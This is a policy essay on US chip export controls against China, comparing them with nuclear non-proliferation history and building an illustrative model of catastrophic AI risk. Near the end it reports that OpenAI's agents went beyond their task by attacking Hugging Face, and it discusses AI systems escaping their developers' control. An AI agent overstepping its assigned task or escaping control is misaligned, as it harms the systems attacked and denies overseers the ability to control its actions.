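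The Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb in 1957, withdrew the promise in June 1959 and recalled its experts in 1960. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) recounts that by then it had already provided key parts for uranium-enrichment and plutonium plants and trained Chinese technicians. Chinese engineers named the project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, using uranium from the enrichment plant. The Soviet Union had ended its help too late to prevent the bomb and had lost most of its influence over the programme.

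### India and Pakistan

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting the next year to agree on common export rules. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their rules in 1978. India didn't test again until 1998, partly by its own choice.

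The rules had more effect on Pakistan, which had begun its weapons programme in 1972. Under American pressure, France backed out of a deal to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. Pakistan enriched uranium instead. The engineer A. Q. Khan had worked for a Dutch company that helped develop enrichment centrifuges, and he returned home in 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. His agents then bought parts from European companies. The early export rules mostly covered complete plants and specialised equipment, so many of these parts were legal to sell.

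China supplied what Khan's agents couldn't buy. According to Kroenig, it gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design between 1981 and 1986, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant worked. Pakistan is thought to have assembled its first weapon in 1990. By then Khan was also selling nuclear technology abroad, and Iran, Libya and North Korea all received some between 1987 and 2002. Supply controls had slowed Pakistan's weapons program, but they had also encouraged a secret buying network that later supplied other countries.

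### India's rocket engines

In 1991 the Soviet space agency agreed to sell its Indian counterpart cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and the technology to make them. The United States objected that the deal broke the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among suppliers, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on both agencies. The next year Russia agreed to sell only finished engines. India first launched a satellite using its own cryogenic engine in January 2014.

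The sanctions held back India's satellite launches for years but did little to slow its missiles. Cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles because liquid hydrogen boils at −253 °C, so crews can't keep a missile fuelled with it for long. India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel. In April 2012, nearly two years before its own cryogenic engine worked, India tested the Agni-V, which can travel more than 5,000 kilometres.

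| Refused help | Time until the country succeeded | What it used instead | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: American nuclear information, 1946 | 6 years | Knowledge from Los Alamos and its own reactors | Little effect on war; may have contributed to the Windscale fire |
| China: Soviet nuclear help, 1959 | 5 years | Soviet equipment already delivered | Later bomb, but less Soviet influence |
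| Pakistan: French plutonium plant, 1978 | About 12 years | Centrifuge designs from Europe, then Chinese help | Later bomb, but sales to three other countries |
| India: Russian engine technology, 1993 | About 20 years | Finished Russian engines, then its own | Almost none, because its missiles used other engines |

These intervals are longer than the delays that the refusals caused, since each country would have needed several years even with help.

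The engine case has a parallel in AI, since a control can delay a technology for years without blocking the dangerous part of it. Chip controls slow the training of large general models, but Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 its skill at cyber-attacks without pre-training a new model.

### Research on nuclear assistance

Kroenig studied "sensitive" nuclear assistance, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material and plants for making that material. He compared individual cases and then ran a statistical analysis of countries from 1945 to 2000. Countries that received this assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, even after he allowed for other explanations.

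He gives four reasons. A proven design saves a country from inventing its own. Foreign experts pass on practical skills that documents leave out, such as how to keep a centrifuge stable when it spins at 300 metres per second. Imports can cost less than developing everything at home. They can also let a country build a bomb before other governments have time to intervene. France's help turned Israel from a country with a small research reactor into a nuclear power in less than a decade, and American intelligence agencies understood what was happening too late to do much about it. Iraq, working largely alone, tried four ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991 before it settled on a fifth.

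But only three of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in the period Kroenig studied (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. He also found that industrialised countries were more likely to acquire them, which matters for chip controls because China is the world's largest manufacturer.

Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler dispute the main result in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*. When they reran the analysis with a broader measure of national strength, which includes population, energy use, steel production and military spending, the effect of assistance disappeared. Only three aided programs succeeded, so the result can depend on how researchers measure a country's strength.

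*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that even peaceful nuclear assistance, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. Nicholas Miller disagrees in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that civilian programmes give countries useful skills, but argues that they also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly to the country. The argument for letting Chinese companies rent American chips is similar, because the United States can monitor how rented chips are used and cut off access.

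### Why controls fail and programmes stall

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that even many developing countries could build simple centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. Export controls can no longer be the main barrier to a bomb for these countries, so governments have to address countries' reasons for wanting one.

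Kemp's argument applies less well to AI chips. A country can make bomb material with centrifuges designed in the 1960s, but it can't train a frontier model on a reasonable number of chips from 2015. Chinese companies have to keep up with technology that improves every year, and their domestic suppliers still can't make lithography machines as good as ASML's. The countries imposing the controls therefore have more to withhold than nuclear suppliers did.

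*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, by Horowitz and Kahn in AI Frontiers, points to the same difference. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually. Nuclear controls have failed once a country has its first bomb, but chip controls can still be useful even if they only keep a rival several months behind. The United States must keep enforcing them for as long as it wants that lead.

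Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, thinks poor management has stopped more nuclear programmes than export controls have. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he counts seven countries that started weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames leaders who interfered with their scientists or set them against one another. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from the 1970s, so its export rules could explain some of the slowdown.

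If Hymans is right, export controls should be least effective against a country with capable, fairly independent engineers. China had such engineers in the 1960s, when senior officials protected the bomb project from much of the surrounding political turmoil. It has many more today, working in competing companies.

### Selection bias

Governments tend to refuse nuclear technology to countries they suspect of wanting a bomb, so denial looks less effective than it is. Suppose ten countries are determined to build a bomb and 40 have little interest. A determined country has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding if it can buy what it needs and a 40 per cent chance if it can't. The others each have a 5 per cent chance.

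If suppliers refuse only the determined countries, about four of those ten will get the bomb, instead of the six that otherwise would have. Two of the other 40 will also get it. Denial will have prevented two bombs, but a researcher who simply compared the groups would find that denied countries were eight times as likely to get one.

Studies of assistance can have the opposite problem and overstate how much it helped. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* argues that governments share sensitive technology mainly to constrain an enemy, not because they need the money. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, which uses more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000, also finds that strategic interests drive cooperation. A country that shares an enemy with a nuclear power probably has its own reasons to want a bomb, and might have built one without help. Researchers can adjust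 for known rivalries, but not for how badly a government privately wants the weapon.

The record of denied countries leaves out some successes. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that the threat of sanctions has kept countries that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The countries that start them anyway mostly have less to lose, so the sanctions that the United States does impose seem to fail.

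The chip controls can't have much of this hidden effect on China. A country could avoid nuclear sanctions by not seeking a bomb, but Washington has not named anything China could do about AI that would end the controls.

### What accompanied denial

President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. According to RAND's *AI for Peace* (2019), India and Pakistan used technology from the programme in their early weapons work, but the programme also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its inspections. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they kept a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament.

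Many countries could also rely on an ally's protection instead of building their own bomb. South Korea tried to buy a French plutonium plant in the 1970s but gave it up in 1976, after the United States warned that the purchase would endanger their alliance, because American protection mattered more to it than the plant. If South Korea had been refused the plant without being offered that protection, it might have started a secret programme instead.

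The chip controls have few of these features.

| Part of the arrangement | Nuclear technology | AI chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty bargain | Most countries gave up the bomb in return for access and a promise of disarmament | None |
| Peaceful access | A right under the treaty | Some H200s and weaker chips, which Washington can stop selling at any time |
| Inspections | By the IAEA | Conditions on buyers and sellers, but no international inspectors |
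| Security guarantees | American protection for its allies | None |
| Agreement among suppliers | Common rules, which the Soviet Union also helped to write | Separate American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions |

The United States could add some of these, for example by giving Chinese companies secure access to chips for ordinary commercial uses in return for inspections. A security guarantee is much harder because it would come from the United States, the country China mainly fears.

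*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that nuclear-style rules may suit AI that could cause serious harm, takes substantial resources to build and relies on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Unlike open-weight models, frontier training fits that description for now, although chips are harder to verify than reactors. Vermeer thinks the rules for genetic engineering may be a better model for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain.

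### Joint control of other countries

The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, and they used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep other countries from getting any, not to embargo each other. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks the United States could have approached China in a similar way in 2022. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he argues that Washington had to choose between treating China as the threat and recruiting it to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. He now proposes that both countries supply AI to the rest of the world, on condition that nobody publishes the weights of dangerous models.

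Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, answers that officials considered joint management but rejected it because they thought it much riskier than a large American lead, which they believed they could achieve. They also doubted that Beijing would cooperate in good faith, because McGuire says it regards arms control as a trick the United States used to win the Cold War. Mallaby, who had recently visited China, found more interest there in governing AI than McGuire's account suggests.

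Nuclear history gives McGuire some support. The Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group while CoCom was restricting its access to computers, so rivals can jointly restrict supplies to other countries even while one embargoes the other. But both superpowers already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting them. China has less reason to help preserve an AI order in which it comes second, and a powerful country that sees the rules as someone else's can do them a great deal of damage. China stayed outside the treaty until 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature, and in the meantime gave Pakistan a bomb design.

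### Sharing safety technology with a rival

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, first on weapons in Europe, where allied troops could get close to American bombs. McGuire says the United States had "some quiet cooperation" with the Russians on the technology, because both countries wanted to prevent theft and unauthorised launches. He hopes for similar cooperation with China on AI.

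The public record suggests that the United States shared the idea of nuclear weapon locks more than the technology. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the locks in a speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. There is no public evidence that Washington gave Moscow working locks or detailed designs during the Cold War. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States spent heavily on protecting Russian warheads in storage and transit, but the money went mostly to better fences, containers and railway wagons.

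The United States was similarly cautious with Pakistan. After the September 11 attacks, American officials considered offering it permissive action links, but legal limits and the fear of revealing secrets about American weapons led them to provide training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites instead. Pakistani officers also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

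The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares such cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that simple safety technologies are easier to share because a rival can work from the general idea. Sharing complex ones, he writes, requires close contact between experts, which can expose secrets on both sides.

American developers could tell Chinese developers how they test models for dangerous abilities, contain AI agents or protect model weights from theft, without selling China any chips. This could matter because a country that withholds a technology may also withhold what it has learned about accidents, as the Windscale fire suggests.

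Some safety methods would also help a rival compete. For example, training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Nuclear locks have a similar drawback, because a government that trusts its locks may be more willing to move weapons close to a border or keep them ready to fire.

### Whether slower proliferation lowered the danger

Slower proliferation probably made nuclear war less likely. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Fewer nuclear powers mean fewer crises between them, fewer false alarms and fewer stockpiles for someone to steal from. Supply controls were only part of the reason proliferation slowed, since many countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one or relied on American protection instead.

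Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist, argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer, because countries that have them fear war more. India and Pakistan provide mixed evidence. They fought over Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, but kept the war limited.

The benefit of a delay depends on its length. Suppose a new nuclear power adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of nuclear war. Delaying it by ten years removes about one percentage point of risk, while delaying it by three months removes 0.025 points. The chip controls have probably delayed Chinese models by about two to three and a half months, so those models would have to add around 40 times as much risk per year as the new nuclear power for the controls to match the benefit of the ten-year delay. That is possible if AI is about to become extremely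 dangerous.

Long delays also raise the risk of attack, because they give enemies more time to strike an unfinished programme. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq pursued enrichment in secret, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian enrichment sites in 2025. Many of the programmes covered in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under IAEA inspection when governments attacked them, so inspections don't always reassure an enemy. A conventional strike is far less destructive than a nuclear war, so slower proliferation can still be worth some added risk of attack.

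The gains may not last. The Belfer Center's *Report of the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security* (2025) warns that more countries may seek nuclear weapons and that the tools for stopping them are weakening. One reason is that American allies have become less sure of American protection, which for decades gave them a reason not to build their own bombs.

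## A worked calculation of the net effect

The controls probably lower some risks and raise others, so their net effect depends on the size of each change. Nobody has measured these changes, but a small model can show which ones matter most. The values used for its risks and factors are illustrative rather than estimated.

Suppose that if China could buy AI chips freely, the chance of catastrophe this century would be 3 per cent from misuse, 8 per cent from loss of control, 3 per cent from great-power war and 2 per cent from lasting concentration of power. The model multiplies each risk by a factor for the effect of the controls, then adds the results:

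total risk = (3% × misuse factor) + (8% × loss-of-control factor) + (3% × war factor) + (2% × power factor)

A factor of 0.80 means the controls cut that risk by a fifth, and 1.20 means they raise it by a fifth. Without controls, every factor is 1.00, so the total is 3 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 16 per cent.

Adding the risks counts a future with two catastrophes twice, so it works only if the risks are small and separate. If the four risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − (0.97 × 0.92 × 0.97 × 0.98), or 15.2 per cent, which is less than one percentage point below the sum of 16 per cent.

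### A favourable and an unfavourable case

In the favourable case, defenders make good use of the extra months before dangerous models spread, American developers spend part of their lead on safety, and Chinese resentment barely raises the risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues think limits on compute greatly weaken rogue actors, which would support a low misuse factor. In the unfavourable case, the delay hardly helps defenders, both countries race harder, and the American lead frightens China's leaders and tempts whoever controls it to abuse it.

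| Risk | Without controls | Favourable factor | Favourable result | Unfavourable factor | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 3% | 0.80 | 2.40% | 0.95 | 2.85% |
| Loss of control | 8% | 0.85 | 6.80% | 1.10 | 8.80% |
| Great-power war | 3% | 1.05 | 3.15% | 1.20 | 3.60% |
| Concentration of power | 2% | 1.00 | 2.00% | 1.20 | 2.40% |
| Total | 16% | | 14.35% | | 17.65% |

The controls lower the total by 1.65 percentage points in the favourable case and raise it by 1.65 in the unfavourable one. The changes are the same size only because of the numbers chosen, so they don't mean that the controls are as likely to help as to harm.

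Someone who mainly fears Chinese domination would also use a power factor below 1.00. Lowering it to 0.80 in the favourable case would cut the total by another 0.4 points.

### Where the sign changes

With the other three factors at their favourable values, misuse, war and concentration of power add up to 2.40 + 3.15 + 2.00 = 7.55 per cent. The total stays below 16 per cent only if loss of control contributes less than 16 − 7.55 = 8.45 per cent, which requires a factor below 8.45 / 8 = 1.056. Even in this favourable case, the controls increase overall risk if they raise the risk of losing control by more than about 6 per cent.

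If the other three factors are unfavourable, those risks add up to 8.85 per cent, and the break-even factor for loss of control is (16 − 8.85) / 8 = 0.894. The controls would then have to cut the risk of losing control by at least 11 per cent to make the world safer.

The other factors can worsen much more before the total reaches 16 per cent. If we start from the favourable case and change only one factor, the misuse factor would have to be 1.35, the war factor 1.60 or the power factor about 1.83.

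Loss of control matters so much partly because it makes up half the total. A 10 per cent change in it moves the total by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 each for misuse and war and 0.2 for concentration of power. It is also the only risk that the controls lower in one case and raise in the other. With a loss-of-control factor of 0.85, the total is below 16 per cent (15.65) even if the other three factors are unfavourable, and with a factor of 1.10, it is above 16 per cent (16.35) even if they are favourable.

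The factor could be above or below 1.00 because a longer lead gives American developers more time for safety work, while racing leaves them less. In an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, racing doubles the speed of development, so researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

### Comparison with published surveys

No one seems to have published an estimate of how much the chip controls change catastrophic risk, or to have surveyed experts about it. Surveys on related questions can still help check the baselines.

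The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people in February 2026, before a meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent. The model's 16 per cent is near the bottom of that range, although it also includes wars that humanity would survive. The organisers acknowledge that people who work on these risks are likely to think them high. A commenter on the survey cites a forecasting tournament in which estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 varied far more, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered zero.

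AI researchers as a whole gave lower figures. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, half the respondents put the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he thought the questions assumed a doomer's perspective. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so few people quit partway through the survey that the median answer would still be 5 per cent even if all of them had been the least concerned.

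Raising all four baselines in proportion doesn't change the break-even factors. If the total were 25 per cent instead of 16, the controls would lower or raise it by about 2.6 points, but the net effect would still change sign at 1.056. The relative sizes of the baselines matter more. If loss of control started at 5 per cent and the other baselines stayed the same, the favourable break-even would rise to 1.09, and a loss-of-control factor of 0.85 would no longer guarantee a lower total.

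Other surveys address the question less directly. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* recorded how 107 people would feel about funding each of 53 goals, but they answered in October and November 2022, when the controls were only weeks old. The research institute MERICS surveyed 766 China experts and observers in late 2025, and nearly 80 per cent expected China to make major or very major progress in AI in 2026 despite the chip restrictions. The controls could still be delaying China, because a country can progress quickly and remain several months behind.

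### Delay, hostility and leaks

Comparing policies requires separating the benefits of delay from the costs of hostility. Suppose the favourable loss-of-control factor of 0.85 combines a 20 per cent cut from delay with a 5 per cent increase from racing and distrust. Delay then removes 0.6 points of misuse risk and 1.6 points of loss-of-control risk, or 2.2 in all. Hostility adds 0.4 points of loss-of-control risk and 0.15 points of war risk, or 0.55 in all. If *d* is the share of the delay that a policy achieves and *h* is the share of the hostility that it causes:

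change in total risk = −2.2 × d + 0.55 × h

With *d* and *h* both at 1, this gives a favourable result of −1.65 points. But China may resent a ban just as much when smugglers get round it. If *h* stays at 1 while leaks reduce *d*, the benefit disappears when *d* falls to 0.25. Controls that lose more than three-quarters of their delay would therefore be worse than free sale, because the remaining delay would not make up for the hostility. If hostility did twice as much harm, the controls would become harmful after losing half of their delay.

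The present controls have probably lost less than that. They multiply the American computing advantage by two to four, and by the earlier estimate, removing all of China's rented, smuggled and licensed chips would multiply it by a further 1.7. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for delay, these chips reduce the delay that China would otherwise face by between ln(1.7) / ln(4 × 1.7) = 28 per cent and ln(1.7) / ln(2 × 1.7) = 43 per cent. All the uncertainty in the estimates of Chinese computing power carries over to this range.

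Better enforcement could therefore gain time with less backlash than a new ban, if Beijing has already reacted to the old one. The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026, is meant to stop American chips from being diverted, according to Chatham House. But enforcement also causes diplomatic friction, as China's complaints about the remote-access rule show.

### Free sale, older chips or tight controls

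**Free sale** would give up the delay, and adopting it now wouldn't remove all the hostility, because Chinese leaders might expect the controls to return.

**Selling only older chips** gives up part of the delay in the hope of reducing hostility. If every other gap were closed, the 879,000 H200s and AMD equivalents that Washington approved by May would raise China's computing power by about a third. On the same logarithmic scale, that would shorten the delay by 15 to 23 per cent. We can only guess how much goodwill the sales would create, but Beijing's decision to leave H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggests that it might not be much.

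**Tight controls on chips and equipment** produce the longest delay if enforcement works, and the equipment controls could extend it by holding back Chinese chip factories. They also give China the most reason to fear falling permanently behind. In a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, David Autor of MIT commented that the key restrictions were on chip-design software and ASML's lithography machines, not on chips. If he is right, Washington could loosen limits on chip sales and still keep much of its long-term advantage, though Chinese developers would get more compute immediately.

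The table applies the formula to these policies. The assumptions are that selling older chips keeps 80 per cent of the delay and half of the hostility, that a repeal leaves half of the hostility, and that controls that leak badly keep 20 per cent of the delay.

| Policy | Share of delay (d) | Share of hostility (h) | Total risk | Total if hostility does twice the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale, no controls ever imposed | 0 | 0 | 16.00% | 16.00% |
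| Free sale after repeal | 0 | 0.5 | 16.28% | 16.55% |
| Older chips only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 14.52% | 14.79% |
| Tight controls, well enforced | 1 | 1 | 14.35% | 14.90% |
| Tight controls, badly leaking | 0.2 | 1 | 16.11% | 16.66% |

In the main column, selling older chips is slightly worse than tight controls. It would be safer only if the share of hostility it removes were more than four times the share of delay it gives up. If hostility does twice the harm, the share of hostility removed only has to be more than twice the share of delay given up, and selling older chips is slightly better than tight controls. Controls that leak badly are worse than both selling older chips and never having had controls. They are also worse than repeal if hostility does twice the harm.

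All these totals start from the favourable case. If the delay did less for safety, or the controls also made a dangerous concentration of power more likely, free sale would look better.

### What the model leaves out

The model gives each policy a single total, but the effects of the controls change over time. Abiri cites researchers who warn that Chinese companies will weaken the controls by designing American parts out of their products or designing around the rules. Suppose the controls lower total risk by 0.3 points a year for five years, then raise it by 0.1 points a year once China makes large numbers of chips that other countries can't count. The total reduction would be 1.5 points after five years, but the later increases would cancel it out over the next 15.

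Economists expect at least part of that pattern. In the same Kent Clark Center poll, 63 per cent, weighted by confidence, agreed that US export controls would substantially raise China's presence in the semiconductor industry over ten years, and 4 per cent disagreed. But Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale thought past restrictions had slowed China, and that if it came to dominate the industry, it would do so despite them. William Nordhaus, also of Yale, doubted that the United States could stop the technology from leaking for more than a few years.

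The timing of dangerous AI therefore affects which policy is safest. The AI safety leaders' median date for a 50 per cent chance of AGI was 2033. If the main danger comes by then, most of the later harms would come too late to matter much. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a catastrophe could come long after the first AGI, from a more powerful system or a change in who controls it. They also describe a danger the model omits, in which people gradually hand power to AI systems that do what their users want.

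The four risks also affect one another. In the survey behind the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 53 per cent of respondents thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment AI governance. Suppose such a conflict has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would double the risk of losing control. If the controls raised the chance of conflict to 12 per cent, the risk of losing control would rise from 8 to about 8.15 per cent, on top of the direct danger of war. Racing can also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis.

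Some risks may move in opposite directions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that evidence against an AI takeover could raise the probability of catastrophic misuse, since an AI that obeys people can also obey a tyrant. If the starting risk were 2 per cent for loss of control and 8 per cent for concentration of power, the total would still be 16 per cent, but the favourable factors would lower it by only 0.75 points, while the unfavourable ones would raise it by 2.25.

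Errors in the factors are probably related too, because the misuse and loss-of-control factors both depend on how far the controls delay Chinese models. If the true delay is close to zero, both benefits disappear while the hostility remains, and the favourable total becomes 16.55 per cent instead of 14.35. If the errors were independent, some would tend to cancel out, and combining them in the usual way would narrow the range from 1.65 points either side of 16 per cent to about 1.1.

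## Where safety-minded analysts divide

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to sell China chips, mostly because they give different answers to five questions.

| Question | Answer that favours tighter controls | Answer that favours looser controls |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI become dangerous? | While China still needs foreign chips | After China can make its own |
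| Would Chinese developers be less careful? | Yes | No, or only because they are behind |
| How would the United States use a lead? | To make AI safer | To go faster or dominate others |
| Would Beijing agree to limits? | Only under pressure | Yes, if Washington eased the pressure |
| Would China have made its own chips anyway? | Yes | No, the controls drove it to |

### Who holds which position

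In January 2025, Dario Amodei made one of the fullest cases for the controls. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have AI smarter than almost all people, and China might pull ahead by devoting more talent and money to military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might keep their lead because AI can help build better AI. He says he wants to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still share in AI's medical and scientific benefits.

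Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that companies must improve their models more slowly, a view he says he came to only in the previous few months. His two reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, are that AI systems now help to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents went beyond their task when they attacked Hugging Face. He wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, companies in democracies to agree on common limits, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In the same essay, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

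So Amodei has changed his mind about speed but not about chips.

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors support limits on compute for a different reason. They want to weaken rogue actors, and they rely on the threat of sabotage to stop any country from trying to dominate the others. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called selling H200s to China unwise.

Paul Triolo is among the firmest critics of the controls. In The Cairo Review, he accepts that governments may have been right to worry about terrorists using advanced AI. But he thinks they were wrong to turn a policy meant for such groups against China, whose companies are among the world's leading AI developers and would have to take part in any worldwide safety rules.

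A government could accept the arguments against racing to AGI and still withhold chips from China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing but take no position on chip export controls, and they even suggest severe economic sanctions as a way to enforce an agreement. They also report Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of an AI race has little evidence behind it and creates mistrust between countries.

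### How soon AI becomes dangerous

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, thinks the right policy depends largely on timing. In a January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, he and Tal Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or reach a long plateau. According to Brookings, they argued that superintelligence would be hard to copy quickly and that China was racing at full speed. They concluded that if superintelligence is achievable, the United States should tighten controls on the whole chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them.

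The February 2026 Brookings commentary agrees that timing matters but draws the opposite conclusion. It claims that AI progress had stalled, with modest gains on some tests and no dramatic breakthroughs. It argues that without superintelligence in prospect, there is little reason to give up the Chinese market.

The claim of a plateau was doubtful even then, and it looks more doubtful now. The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising faster since 2024, and it kept rising through 2026. Mythos Preview, which is skilled at cyber-attacks, followed in April. These results undercut the reason Brookings gave for thinking superintelligence isn't close, though they don't prove that it is.

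Parts of the Brookings argument don't depend on AI progress reaching a plateau. American companies lose sales in China however fast AI improves, although this affects catastrophic risk only if Chinese buyers switch to chips that other countries can't count or withhold. Chinese companies have also built capable models despite the controls, so the controls haven't stopped Chinese AI, though they may still have delayed it.

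The commentary also says that Z.ai's GLM-5 relied entirely on Chinese chips. If so, withholding Nvidia's chips would hardly slow the company. But its next flagship model may be delayed into 2027, partly because of the new limits on rented compute. This suggests that Z.ai still needs foreign chips.

Triolo uses short timelines as an argument against the controls. In 2025 he wrote that some supporters expected to wait a decade for a clear American advantage. If AGI arrives much sooner, he argued, the controls will have damaged relations with China without producing that advantage in time. Amodei expected China's chip shortage to matter sooner, because he thought AI smarter than almost all people would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

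China now has more chips than Amodei hoped. The October estimate puts its total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, but many companies share them and many of the chips are weak, so perhaps no single developer can use millions. Amodei also thought it would be hard to hide even $10 billion of smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. At $25,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, and known cases account for less than half of that.

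Some critics think the controls do harm even if superintelligence is a century away. Countries usually reserve embargoes on important civilian goods for governments that have broken basic rules, for example by invading a neighbour. If China faces such an embargo without having done so, it has less to lose by using force.

### Whether Chinese developers would be less careful

Amodei describes DeepSeek's staff as smart and curious, but objects to the authoritarian government they answer to. His argument for export controls would hold even if Chinese companies had excellent safety records, because an aggressive government can still use a carefully built AI system.

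Someone who mainly fears loss of control needs to show that Chinese systems would be more likely to escape their developers. The evidence for this is thin. Tests in 2026 found weak safeguards in several Chinese models, but the tests mostly measured whether a model would help an attacker, not whether its developer can control it. Some of the worst known incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, involved American models.

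Triolo thinks more contact would encourage caution. In The Cairo Review, he describes a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025 at which China introduced its AI Safety and Development Institute, a network of organisations that work on testing models. Chinese safety researchers also joined staff from OpenAI and Anthropic at a conference in Singapore. He wants Chinese companies to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. But he concedes that no leading Chinese AI company came to Singapore and that Beijing's position was unclear. American blacklists have made it harder for some Chinese organisations to attend international conferences.

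If Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, delaying them makes an accident less likely. If they are about as careful, delay mainly affects which country builds powerful AI first. They might also cut corners because they are behind, in which case export controls would cause some of the carelessness that supporters cite to justify the controls.

### Whether the United States would use a lead well

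In a late-2024 essay that Triolo quotes, Amodei says he wants a coalition of democracies to secure its own chip supply, restrict its adversaries' supply and use the resulting lead in AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries preferred to stop competing. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace.

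Since September he has also wanted American companies to use their lead to slow down. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express. But that is longer than the lead. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and don't slow down. If American developers take an extra 12 to 24 months to reach a dangerous ability, Chinese developers will reach it five to 17 months before them.

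Slower American progress would give Chinese developers less to copy, so the real gap would probably be smaller. But the two to three and a half months that the controls seem to provide wouldn't cover a year-long slowdown. A slowdown that long would require a much longer lead or Beijing's cooperation, and Amodei asks for both. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". It adds that President Trump, whose government controls chip exports, also wants to stay ahead of China but has attacked Amodei's call to slow down.

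Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei hasn't shown how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also sees a contradiction, because if AI became powerful enough to outweigh those factors, there would be no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This objection is most serious for people who want the United States to lead without slowing down, since slowing down is meant to prevent that loss of control.

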